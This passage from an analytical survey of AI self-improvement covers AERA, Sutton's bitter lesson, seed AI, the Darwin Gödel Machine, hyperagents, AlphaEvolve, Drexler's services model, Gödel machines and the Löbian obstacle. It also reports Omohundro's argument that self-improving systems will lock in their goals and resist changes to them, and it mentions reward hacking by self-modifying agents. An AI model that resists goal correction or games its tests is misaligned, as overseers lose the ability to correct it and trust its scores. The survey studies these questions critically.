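No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. If a program did, someone could write a second program that ran the first and always printed the opposite of its prediction. The output would follow a simple rule, yet the first program would get every digit wrong. For this reason Hall calls the result only suggestive. But he sees no barrier to ever better approximations, and concludes that no theorem can set a fixed limit on learning.

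The conclusion is sound for prediction, but it does not show that a program can raise the limit on its own abilities. An approximation to Solomonoff's method can improve by running for longer, with no change to the program, much as a computer can improve with more memory. The computing power needed may also be far beyond anything people could build.

Hall also argues from biology. Living cells can reproduce themselves, which no factory can do. Evolution also searches for new structures and builds on what it finds, much as AM did, so one might have expected it to stall at single-celled life. Since it did not, Hall infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as evolution's products become more complex, and that software might use the same technique, though he does not know what it is.

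Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and may become too set in their ways to accept a better theory. Science has repeatedly replaced its basic theories, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. He also uses this example to answer the argument from inductive bias. Individuals often have the wrong bias for a problem, but a community can try many biases until one fits. If people can build a machine with human intelligence, he argues, they can build a community of such machines that works as science does.

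| Step in Hall's case | What he offers for it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed ceiling applies to all learners | Solomonoff's method | Argument from a proof, but only about prediction |
| Software could get past the point where AM stalled | Cells and evolution | Analogy |
| Science can learn without limit | Its record of replacing basic theories | Extrapolation from history |
| A community of machines could do the same | Its likeness to a community of scientists | Analogy |
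| One average mind may fall just short | About 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers | Conjecture |

Hall concludes that there is no scope for unlimited feedback until machines reach the level of research scientists and there is a community of them. The steps in the table do not establish this. If science can learn without limit, a community of researchers is enough for open-ended learning, but something else might be too. Hall allows that a more elegant mechanism may exist.

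The analogy between machines and scientists also has a weakness. Hall argues that a community does better than an individual because its members have different biases. A thousand copies of one program would start with the same bias and might all get stuck in the same place. They would need some way to become different from one another and to tell which of them was right.

### AERA: a learner grown from a seed

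Hall did not propose a design for a universal learner. Nivel and colleagues built a less ambitious system called AERA, which they intended to grow from a small seed of code into a controller for machinery in environments that nobody could fully describe in advance. They called its self-improvement bounded, because its computing power, knowledge and designers' goals would always limit it. They also prevented it from rewriting the part that managed its motivations. They assumed that any system needs some "innate" knowledge before it can acquire more.

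The seed for their test agent, S1, contained a few commands, such as moving a hand, grasping, releasing and pointing, and some knowledge of what those commands would do. It also contained categories for what S1 would sense, such as an object's colour or a speaker's role, and a few top-level goals. One goal was to please an interviewer, which S1 achieved when the interviewer thanked it or asked a new question.

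AERA stores what it learns as many small models, each linking one pattern of events to another. For example, a model might link the movement of a hand holding a cube to the movement of the cube. The system can use this model forwards to predict that the cube will move when the hand does, or backwards to derive the subgoal of moving the hand from the goal of moving the cube.

When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, AERA looks at what happened beforehand and builds new models that might explain the result. It then scores each model by dividing its number of correct predictions by its total number of predictions plus one. A model that is right in two out of two predictions scores 0.67, and one that is right in 99 out of 99 scores 0.99. New models therefore have little influence until they have a record of success, and AERA discards those that keep failing. This procedure has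 clear inductive biases, since AERA treats whatever came before an event as a possible cause and can relate quantities only through linear equations.

AERA models itself in the same way as its surroundings. Whenever a model makes a prediction, the system records this as an event, so it can learn the conditions under which its own models succeed or fail. It also records missed deadlines and cancelled tasks, and could use these records to consider fewer possibilities when it runs short of time. Nivel and colleagues built this last feature but did not use it in S1.

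In the first experiment, S1 watched two people who appeared to each other as figures on a screen. One told the other to pick up cubes and spheres and put them somewhere else. After about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns, S1 could take over either role without mistakes. It had learned to grasp an object before moving it, to connect "there" with a pointing gesture, and to use "it" for the object that currently mattered most.

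The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words. S1 received no grammar. After watching for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns, it could again play either part without error. The people it watched had a time limit, and the interviewer sometimes interrupted near the end. When S1 was the interviewer and a person deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted too, although it had never seen this situation.

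These are impressive results for such a small seed. But the people S1 watched were two of its developers, and the team judged S1's performance themselves. The experiments are also better evidence of learning than of recursive self-improvement. Nivel and colleagues argue that better models direct the system's attention to more relevant events, which helps it learn even better models. To show this, they would have had to measure whether S1 learned faster as it went on, but they counted its mistakes after it had finished learning instead.

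Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that AERA learned only from surprises and had trouble with causes it could not observe. It also had no curiosity, so it could not form a hypothesis and test it by experiment. S1 could become a competent interviewer because people showed it interviews, but it could not work out what to study next. Nivel and colleagues also write that a general claim of bounded self-improvement requires showing that the method scales up, and that their work was too recent to have shown this.

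### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, most researchers tried to build in their understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In each case, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress.

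Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for finding knowledge, chiefly search and learning. This is nearly the opposite of Lenat's plan for Cyc. Turing also wanted the child machine to contain little, but his reason was that it would be easier to program, whereas Sutton thinks that building in more makes the machine worse in the long run.

The examples are good evidence against relying on hand-built knowledge when computing power is growing quickly, but they do not show that a learner can do without human knowledge altogether. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear result, so a program can play millions of games against itself and determine who won each one. Even the image-recognition networks that Sutton praises have some built-in assumptions. Convolution, for example, applies the same small detector to every part of an image, which assumes that an edge looks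 the same wherever it appears.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the argument to language models. They grant that human data has given these models a breadth that earlier reinforcement learning lacked. But they think the supply of useful human data is running out, and that imitation alone is unlikely to take a system beyond human ability in many important fields. An agent that imitated the thinking of a thousand years ago might explain a physical problem in religious terms, and would have to test its ideas against the world to do better. They argue that agents therefore need data from their own actions, and that this data can improve as the agents do.

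Such agents would learn over months or years, whereas most language systems carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next. Their rewards would come from the measured effects of their actions. For example, a health assistant might learn from changes in its user's sleep and heart rate rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice. Silver and Sutton think that relying on an expert's opinion limits the agent, because the agent cannot discover a better strategy if the expert doesn't see that strategy's value.

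Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a system that checks proofs. Nearly all of its data therefore came from experience. To find out whether it also needed the human proofs, researchers would have to train the same program without them.

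Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in September 2025, defends starting with human text. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared it to fossil fuel, which will run out but did not lead civilisation into a dead end. He thinks imitation can obviously help a model learn better from real results afterwards. He also describes imitation as a form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts only one token (a word or part of a word). This describes the procedure fairly, but the model is still rewarded for matching what a person wrote, which does not teach it whether the text was true.

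The evidence so far supports Patel's view of how to start. For open-ended work, the strongest learners all began with human text. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, which shows that a learner can do without human examples where a simulator and an exact score are available. Silver and Sutton's own proposal also seems to depend on human text. In their example, a user asks an agent to "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would have to understand the request before the agent could start learning from experience, and at present machines get that understanding mainly from human text.

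## The case for programming ability as the threshold

A learner of the kind Sutton wants could gain knowledge for years without changing the learning procedure that people wrote for it. A machine that could program might rewrite that procedure too, so some researchers have treated programming as the ability that self-improvement depends on.

In a 1951 review of a book on calculating machines, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine would probably cross the threshold from people's intellectual inferior to their superior "if the machine could do its own programming" (quoted on the quotation page *recursive self-improvement*). Programming includes both working out a method and writing it down as instructions. Compilers soon took over much of the writing without making computers cleverer than people, so Good's remark is plausible only if the machine also works out the method.

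Good made his fuller argument, for an intelligence explosion, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In 1951 he had expected programming ability to bring general superiority, but in 1965 he started from general superiority and derived the ability to design machines. The later argument is easier to defend, because designing machines is intellectual work. But it doesn't show that a machine good at programming and mediocre at everything else could improve itself very far.

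### Seed AI

Yudkowsky's seed AI is meant to rewrite itself. According to *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry by prhodes, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues, it must understand the purpose, syntax and architecture of its own code to do so. It must also keep its original goals as it changes. A system that knows only the syntax of a piece of code might make it run faster. To decide whether to replace the code, the system has to know what it is for and which other parts rely on it.

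Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, uses the genetic code to show why this understanding matters. Cells read DNA in three-letter words, of which there are 64, but these specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning one of the spare words to a new amino acid would alter every protein whose gene already contained that word, and the organism would survive only if millions of other changes happened at the same moment. Evolution cannot coordinate changes like that, but a programmer can find every place that relies on the old meaning and edit them all together.

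Yudkowsky describes five levels of organisation in a mind. From the bottom up, they are code, sensory systems such as vision, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation, in which a mind uses many thoughts to explain, predict, plan or design something. To design a bicycle, for example, a mind has to get from "good transport" to "fast propulsion", then to a wheel pushing on the ground, and eventually to spokes and tyres. Redesigning a program also requires working down from a purpose to the parts that achieve it. He therefore argues that the ability to rewrite oneself depends on general intelligence and is "not a workaround" for it.

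The entry by prhodes and colleagues suggests instead that a seed AI would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach the human level through many rewrites. This differs less from Yudkowsky's view than it seems to, because he also thought the first complete mind might be very weak. He expected its programmers to do most of the early work, while the system began by improving small parts of itself using simple performance measures they supplied.

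He expected an AI to eventually have several advantages over human programmers. It might perceive code as directly as people perceive a scene, whereas people have to reason about code abstractly. It would not get bored, and it could inspect its own workings and add hardware. It could also carry out billions of simple steps a second, while neurons fire at most about 200 times a second.

The largest potential advantage was recursion, in which a system improves the intelligence that makes its improvements. Human culture grew quickly because each discovery made others easier, but the brains making the discoveries stayed much the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement and the recursive kind strong. He did not think recursion guaranteed rapid growth, because a system that had redesigned only a few small parts of itself might find a second round of improvements but not a third.

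In 2007, Hall likewise expected that early human-level AIs would not be programmers, just as most people are not. Instead, language models could write useful programs while they still failed at many things that ordinary people do easily, and Anthropic says its models now write most of the company's new code. Nobody had to build Yudkowsky's five levels by hand first, although pretraining may have produced something that serves the same purpose. Because AI systems could program this early, researchers can now test what programming ability contributes to self-improvement without waiting for a machine that surpasses people at everything.

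### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical system. An extra tool, for example, might improve or worsen a coding agent's performance, depending on how its language model uses the tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) makes the change without a proof and tests the result.

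The first agent was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a small scaffold that gave it two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. This agent was the first member of an archive, which grew as the DGM repeated the same cycle 80 times.

A cycle begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If an agent has solved a share *α* of its test tasks and has *n* children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

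1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the DGM is more likely to choose it despite its lower score. The formula favours both high-scoring agents and agents that the search has barely explored.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and proposes one improvement. It is instructed to suggest something that would help with any project, rather than a fix for that task. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming job, except that it must edit its own code, and the edited version is its child.

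The child first attempts ten tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The DGM discards any other child.

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of tasks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix problems that people have reported in real software projects, and hidden tests check the fix. The best agent solved 50.0 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The full set gives the better estimate, because a search tends to pick an agent that was partly lucky on the tasks used to choose it. The SWE-bench score also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be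 somewhat high.

The improvements were sensible engineering. Later agents could view particular lines of a file and replace a particular phrase. They also made several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account, and had a model choose the best one. These changes were all to the scaffold, and the model's weights stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues left rewriting the training code to future work because of its cost and complexity.

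Some of the changes also helped other models. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with the first scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. The gains on Polyglot were much smaller. The DGM had developed the Polyglot scaffold for agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini, and moving it to the two Claude models raised their scores by only 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues count this as further evidence that the improvements generalise, which seems too favourable a reading of such small gains.

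SWE-bench later turned out to be a poor measure. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset checked by people, and assumed that all its tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released the subset, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. These flaws do not obviously explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because both agents used the same model and were scored on the same tests. But they make it unclear how much of the rise came from better programming, since a search can also find changes that only help an agent pass faulty tests.

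A related worry is that o1 had access to the hidden tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of memorised answers, though agents that modify themselves can hack their rewards in less obvious ways. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, which is better evidence of a real gain than its SWE-bench score alone.

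### Whether the improver improved

McCarthy's third feature requires the mechanism that makes the improvements to improve too, not only the score. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ablations, experiments that remove or disable one part of a system to see what it contributes.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
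| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) raised its SWE-bench score by 30 points, compared with 19 points when the first agent made every edit. An unchanging programmer, with tests and an archive, was therefore enough for nearly two-thirds of the gain. The other 11 points suggest that the later agents had become better at producing improvements. In the full DGM, 51.3 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every edit.

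This evidence is encouraging but thin. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run in which the first agent made every edit cost about $10,000, so the comparison doesn't show which version would do better on the same budget.

The archive mattered more than self-improvement did. Without the archive, an agent that could program and rewrite itself gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because one bad edit became the starting point for every later edit. The archive let the DGM return to older agents or keep building on one whose performance had temporarily dropped. The best SWE-bench agent's lineage included two such drops. Programming ability was not enough here without a good way to search for better agents.

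The DGM could not edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, or the step in which o1 proposed improvements. It could get better at improving itself only because its test tasks and its self-modification were both programming. If the test tasks had been writing poetry, getting better at them would not have made it better at editing code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed part of this limitation. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can edit itself. A separate editor above the meta agent would itself have needed something to improve it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Gödel Agent, also made its own modification procedure editable. According to Ren and colleagues, Gödel Agent does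 so by "monkey patching", which means changing a program while it is running.

The hyperagents did about as well as the DGM on Polyglot, although nobody had designed them for programming tasks. Tests in other fields were more informative. In one, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The first agent scored zero, and the best hyperagents had a median score of 71 per cent over five runs. When the original meta agent made every edit, the median stayed at zero.

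Those zeros make the improvement look larger than it was. Random guessing would get half of the decisions right, and the first agent scored zero only because it failed to give its answers in the required format. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the DGM whose instructions they had rewritten by hand for the new tasks. It scored 59 per cent, and the difference between its score and the hyperagents' was not statistically significant. The editable procedure therefore replaced adaptation by hand, but was not clearly better.

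Zhang and colleagues used a transfer experiment to separate skill at the task from skill at improvement. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the meta agents, let each run for 50 rounds, and measured how much better the best new task agent did than the starting one.

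| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, so it had learned something about making improvements that was useful in a field it had never seen. This is the best evidence in these experiments for McCarthy's third feature. Among other things, the hyperagents had written code to track scores across generations and started to keep notes. One note recorded that a recent change had made the reviewer accept 94 per cent of papers, and a later note described how the next version corrected this.

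But the head start did not last. In a longer, 200-round experiment where the meta agents could keep changing, those that started with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those that started afresh reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first agent had again started at zero because of the format of its answers, so part of what transferred may have been the ability to fix formatting problems quickly.

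The language model, the tasks and the evaluation method stayed fixed, as did the way parents were chosen in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. To do that, they would have to show that improvements kept coming faster, or at least that each better meta agent produced a still better one. The transfer experiment shows that some meta agents were better than the first, which is a necessary but much smaller step.

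### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, can program but mostly works on algorithms that people give it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that a user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any new version. The starting program can be very crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve then picks a program from its database and asks a language model to edit it, with some other programs included as inspiration. It runs the edited program, scores it and stores the result for later rounds.

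AlphaEvolve's work closely resembles the early work that Yudkowsky expected of a seed AI, in which the system works on small parts and people supply clear measures of performance. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case in 56 years. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent.

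Much of this became possible because the underlying model got better at programming. Google DeepMind (2025) dates the approach to 2023, when an earlier system, FunSearch, used a language model to write single functions. FunSearch changed at most about 20 lines of code, needed millions of samples from its model and did not benefit from a larger one. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples and performs better with a better model.

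AlphaEvolve also helped to train its own base model, Gemini. According to Google Cloud, it made an important kernel (a small routine that the computer runs many times) 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. If those figures are right, the kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even eliminating its running time would have saved only about 5 per cent. Ten separate savings of 1 per cent would add up to a little under 10 per cent. The feedback loop between AlphaEvolve and Gemini is real, but this gain only makes the next model slightly faster to train. The model becomes more able only if Google uses the saved time for further training.

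People also contribute more than a list of inputs suggests. *AlphaEvolve* excludes problems that need manual experiments, because the system depends on automatic scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their goals and evaluation methods. Although AlphaEvolve could write the programs, the experts still had to work out what would count as a valid solution, and they often discovered what they had failed to specify only when they saw the early results.

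In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) describes AI development as a collection of services, such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, and building, testing and upgrading a system. A different program could perform each one. He argues that AI could speed up its own development as more of these services became automatic, because AI would help to produce better AI, which would make further automation easier. The improvement would be recursive, but no single agent would have to understand or rewrite itself.

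Drexler thinks that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than such a collection of services and would add little to it. A translation program doesn't need to contain the tools for developing translation programs. A separate development system can have far more computing power, and it can learn from many deployed products at once, as when a company pools the experience of all its self-driving cars. Developers can also test a stable product thoroughly before release, which is harder with a product that keeps changing itself.

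AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini supports Drexler's claim that useful feedback does not require self-modification. In ablations, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored higher when improved agents made the edits. This suggests that better programmers help, but it does not show that a programmer has to modify itself. The agents in the archive stayed unchanged. A parent produced an edited version, a fixed program tested it, and the version became a possible parent only if it passed. Drexler's developers could upgrade their development tools in the same way.

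His argument is weaker on whether anyone would want self-modifying agents. He thought there would be remarkably little incentive to build risky ones, yet researchers have built several experimental systems that edit their own scaffolds. One attraction is that people don't have to adapt such a system to each new field themselves. The hyperagents, for example, matched a DGM that people had adapted by hand.

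In Drexler's view, programming ability is still important because some service has to write and revise the code, but a system that cannot program may improve through the work of another that can. He also thought that programming alone would not supply new search spaces or basic innovations in how AI systems learn, which would depend on human insight "for some time to come".

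## The case for explicit and stable goals

Self-improvement requires a way to tell better from worse, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores on coding tasks. An edit that makes an agent slower but more careful is an improvement if the tasks reward correct answers, but a setback if they reward speed. Some researchers go further and argue that a self-improving system needs its own goal, which it states explicitly and keeps while the rest of the system changes.

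### Five attributes of a goal

"Having a goal" can mean several things. Samuel's checkers program had some of them and lacked others.

| Attribute | What it means | In Samuel's program |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit representation | The system contains a statement of the goal and can consult it when judging a change | The piece advantage was part of every evaluation, but the program could not reason about it |
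| Degrees of success | Outcomes can be better or worse, not only successes or failures | The piece advantage could be large or small |
| Division into subgoals | The system can adopt intermediate targets | None, beyond looking a few moves ahead |
| Preservation | The goal stays the same when the system changes itself | Learning could not alter the piece advantage |
| Openness to correction | People can change the goal if they chose it badly | Samuel could reverse the sign |

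Preserving the goal and keeping it open to correction did not conflict here, because Samuel, not the program, could change it. They may conflict in a system that controls its own code, because safeguards that protect the goal from the system's own mistakes may also stop its designers from changing it.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that stores its goal as a formula and proves theorems about it. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite serves the goal better than making no change. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself.

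The formula is a utility function, which assigns a number to each situation the machine might be in. A typical choice is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *s* is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its surroundings, *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present step and *T* is the last step of the machine's life. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A designer could choose a different function, such as the reward in the worst case.

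The initial software consists of an ordinary problem solver, perhaps a poor one, that interacts with the world and collects rewards, and a proof searcher that looks for rewrites worth making at the same time. The proof searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. These describe how each instruction changes the hardware's state, which events bring rewards or costs, and what the designer knows about the surroundings. They also include the rules of arithmetic and probability, the utility function and the machine's own initial code. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text. The machine can also observe part of its memory and add the result as a new theorem.

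The searcher writes a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite, then tries to prove a "target theorem" about some moment *t*₁ in the near future:

u(run the candidate at *t*₁) > u(keep searching at *t*₁)

If it finds a proof before *t*₁ arrives, the machine hands control to the candidate, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

To illustrate the comparison, suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step. Rewrite A would take 100 steps to install, during which the machine would neither earn nor search. After that, the machine would earn 2 points per step. If the searcher kept going, it would also find rewrite B, which would take 100 steps to install too but would let the machine earn 4 points per step.

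| Course of action | Points if B takes 200 more steps of search | Points if B takes 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Install A and stop searching | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Install A, keep searching, then install B | 2,800 | 2,000 |
| Wait for B | 3,000 | 1,800 |

If B is 200 steps away, installing A now is a mistake even though it would double the machine's earnings. The target theorem for A is then false, so a machine with true axioms will never prove it. If B is 600 steps away, the machine should install a version of A that keeps searching.

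This comparison requires some information about what the machine's own search will find, which is usually hard to get without running the search. Schmidhuber points out that the machine does not need exact values, only proof of which value is larger. For example, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is clearly worthwhile if the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. His machine might even spend 10 years of a 100-year lifetime building faster hardware. If it received no reward during those 10 years, the new hardware would have to increase its rate of reward by more than 11 per cent to make up for the lost time.

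The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. It therefore cannot adopt a bogus function that gives huge rewards for nothing. Judging every change by its present goal preserves that goal, so the machine needs no separate mechanism to protect it. But a stable goal does not always keep self-improvement going. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

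### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", by which he means that making the rewrite is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The result follows almost directly from the target theorem, because "keep searching" already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. The proof for one rewrite must also account for its effects on all later ones.

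This guarantee is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. The rewrite is the best choice relative to the given axioms, utility function and searcher, and a different searcher might have found something much better. Axioms can also be consistent and still describe the hardware or the world wrongly, in which case the machine may prove that a harmful change is useful. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself, either. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove some true statements, and the machine has to ignore every useful change that it cannot prove useful.

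Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anyone, because people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. The Darwin Gödel Machine is evidence against his argument, because its agents improved through edits that nobody had proved useful. A Gödel machine could use test results in its proofs too, but its designer would first have to supply axioms that link past scores to future rewards.

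Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because the search could take so long. The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, giving each a share of the time equal to its assumed probability. In a language with ten instructions, a program six instructions long has a probability of one in a million. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search may take about a billion steps, or one second on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. For a program of 20 instructions, the same calculation gives more than 3 million years. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in a limited sense because the slowdown, a factor of a million or 10²⁰ in these examples, doesn't grow as the problems get harder, but a real machine would still have to wait that long.

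Good axioms would shorten the proofs, and Schmidhuber leaves open which ones to include. Someone would also have to describe a real computer, its software and its surroundings in formal logic. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Steunebrink said that building a Gödel machine was still "ongoing work". He said that programmers once used self-modifying code to save memory, but mostly gave it up because it caused so many errors. He hoped that automated reasoning could now make such code safe.

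### Omohundro's argument that goals become explicit

Schmidhuber gave his machine an explicit goal at the start. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that a self-improving system would develop one even if its designers had not given it one. He says such a system will clarify its goals, express them as a utility function and protect that function from change. He also argues that it will model its own operation, because almost any goal gives it a reason to improve itself, and it has to understand how it works to do that well.

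An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. In the talk *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) describes an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive round all three and end up where it began, with less fuel and time. Inconsistent beliefs can also lose an agent money. If it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever happens.

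Omohundro relies on a theorem from economics, which he restates in terms of such losses. An agent that can never incur them must act as though it had a utility function and a set of probabilities and chose the action with the highest expected utility. A self-improving system would look for and remove its own weaknesses, so he expects very different designs to end up acting this way.

Once a system has a utility function, it has a strong reason to keep it. A version with a different function would pursue something else, which the present function would usually rate as bad. Omohundro expects the system to copy the function and lock the copies away. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess robot that resists anyone who tries to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. A system might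 still accept a change if refusing would serve its present goals even worse. For example, a very poor system might accept payment to promote someone's products, and a defeated one might agree to a partial change of goals to avoid destruction.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, separate a weak version of this thesis from a strong one. They consider the weak version, that AI systems *could* develop these tendencies, almost certainly true. The strong version, that AI systems very likely *would* develop them, needs further assumptions.

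People are the main counterexample offered to the claim that any intelligent agent will want to improve itself. They are intelligent and pursue goals, but many do not try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. The objection is fair, but it is weaker against the claim about what happens during self-improvement, because people cannot rewrite their own brains.

Armstrong and colleagues also question whether removing every inconsistency would be worth the trouble. Real agents can't calculate the expected utility of everything they might do, so they would get only part of the benefit. People have inconsistent preferences but don't keep losing money to the same trick, and an AI system might also keep its losses small. Adopting a utility function is also risky, because an agent that maximises one sacrifices everything the function leaves out. A system with a poor understanding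 of its own values might therefore lose some of them for good. Groups of agents might also agree not to become strict maximisers so that they can get along.

Any sequence of decisions fits some utility function, however strange, so calling a system a utility maximiser predicts little unless the function is fairly simple. Armstrong and colleagues still find Omohundro's account useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. Designers can ask how their system differs from the model and whether the difference makes it safer.

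Even the strong version does not make explicit goals a precondition for self-improvement. If Omohundro is right, systems acquire such goals by improving themselves, so they must be able to start improving without them.

### Trusting a successor

A system that wants to preserve its goal has to judge whether its next version will pursue that goal. The next version will judge the one after that, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that passes on its goals in this way as "tiling" itself, like a repeating floor pattern. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only after proving that an action meets their goal, and found that these agents have trouble trusting successors that reason as they do.

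Suppose a parent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system *S*, that the action is safe, and it is trying to build a successor that follows the same rule. The parent cannot check each of the successor's future actions, because the situations the successor will face are unknown. It could try to argue in general terms that the successor will act only when *S* proves the action is safe, so whatever the successor does will be safe. This argument assumes that whatever *S* proves is true, and the parent has to justify that assumption within *S* itself.

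Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. It states that if *S* proves "if *S* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *S* already proves *P*. Suppose *S* could prove that all its own proofs were reliable. It could then prove, in particular, that if it proved 1 = 2, then 1 would equal 2. By Löb's theorem, it would therefore prove that 1 = 2. So a consistent system cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, and the parent's general argument fails. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

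The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine. Suppose it considers switching to a slightly faster proof searcher. The natural way to prove that the new version will do well is to argue that it, too, will make only changes it has proved to be useful. This again requires assuming that what the formal system proves is true. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, because it covers only rewrites that the machine has proved to be useful. But some sensible rewrites may have no such proof, or may need a much harder one.

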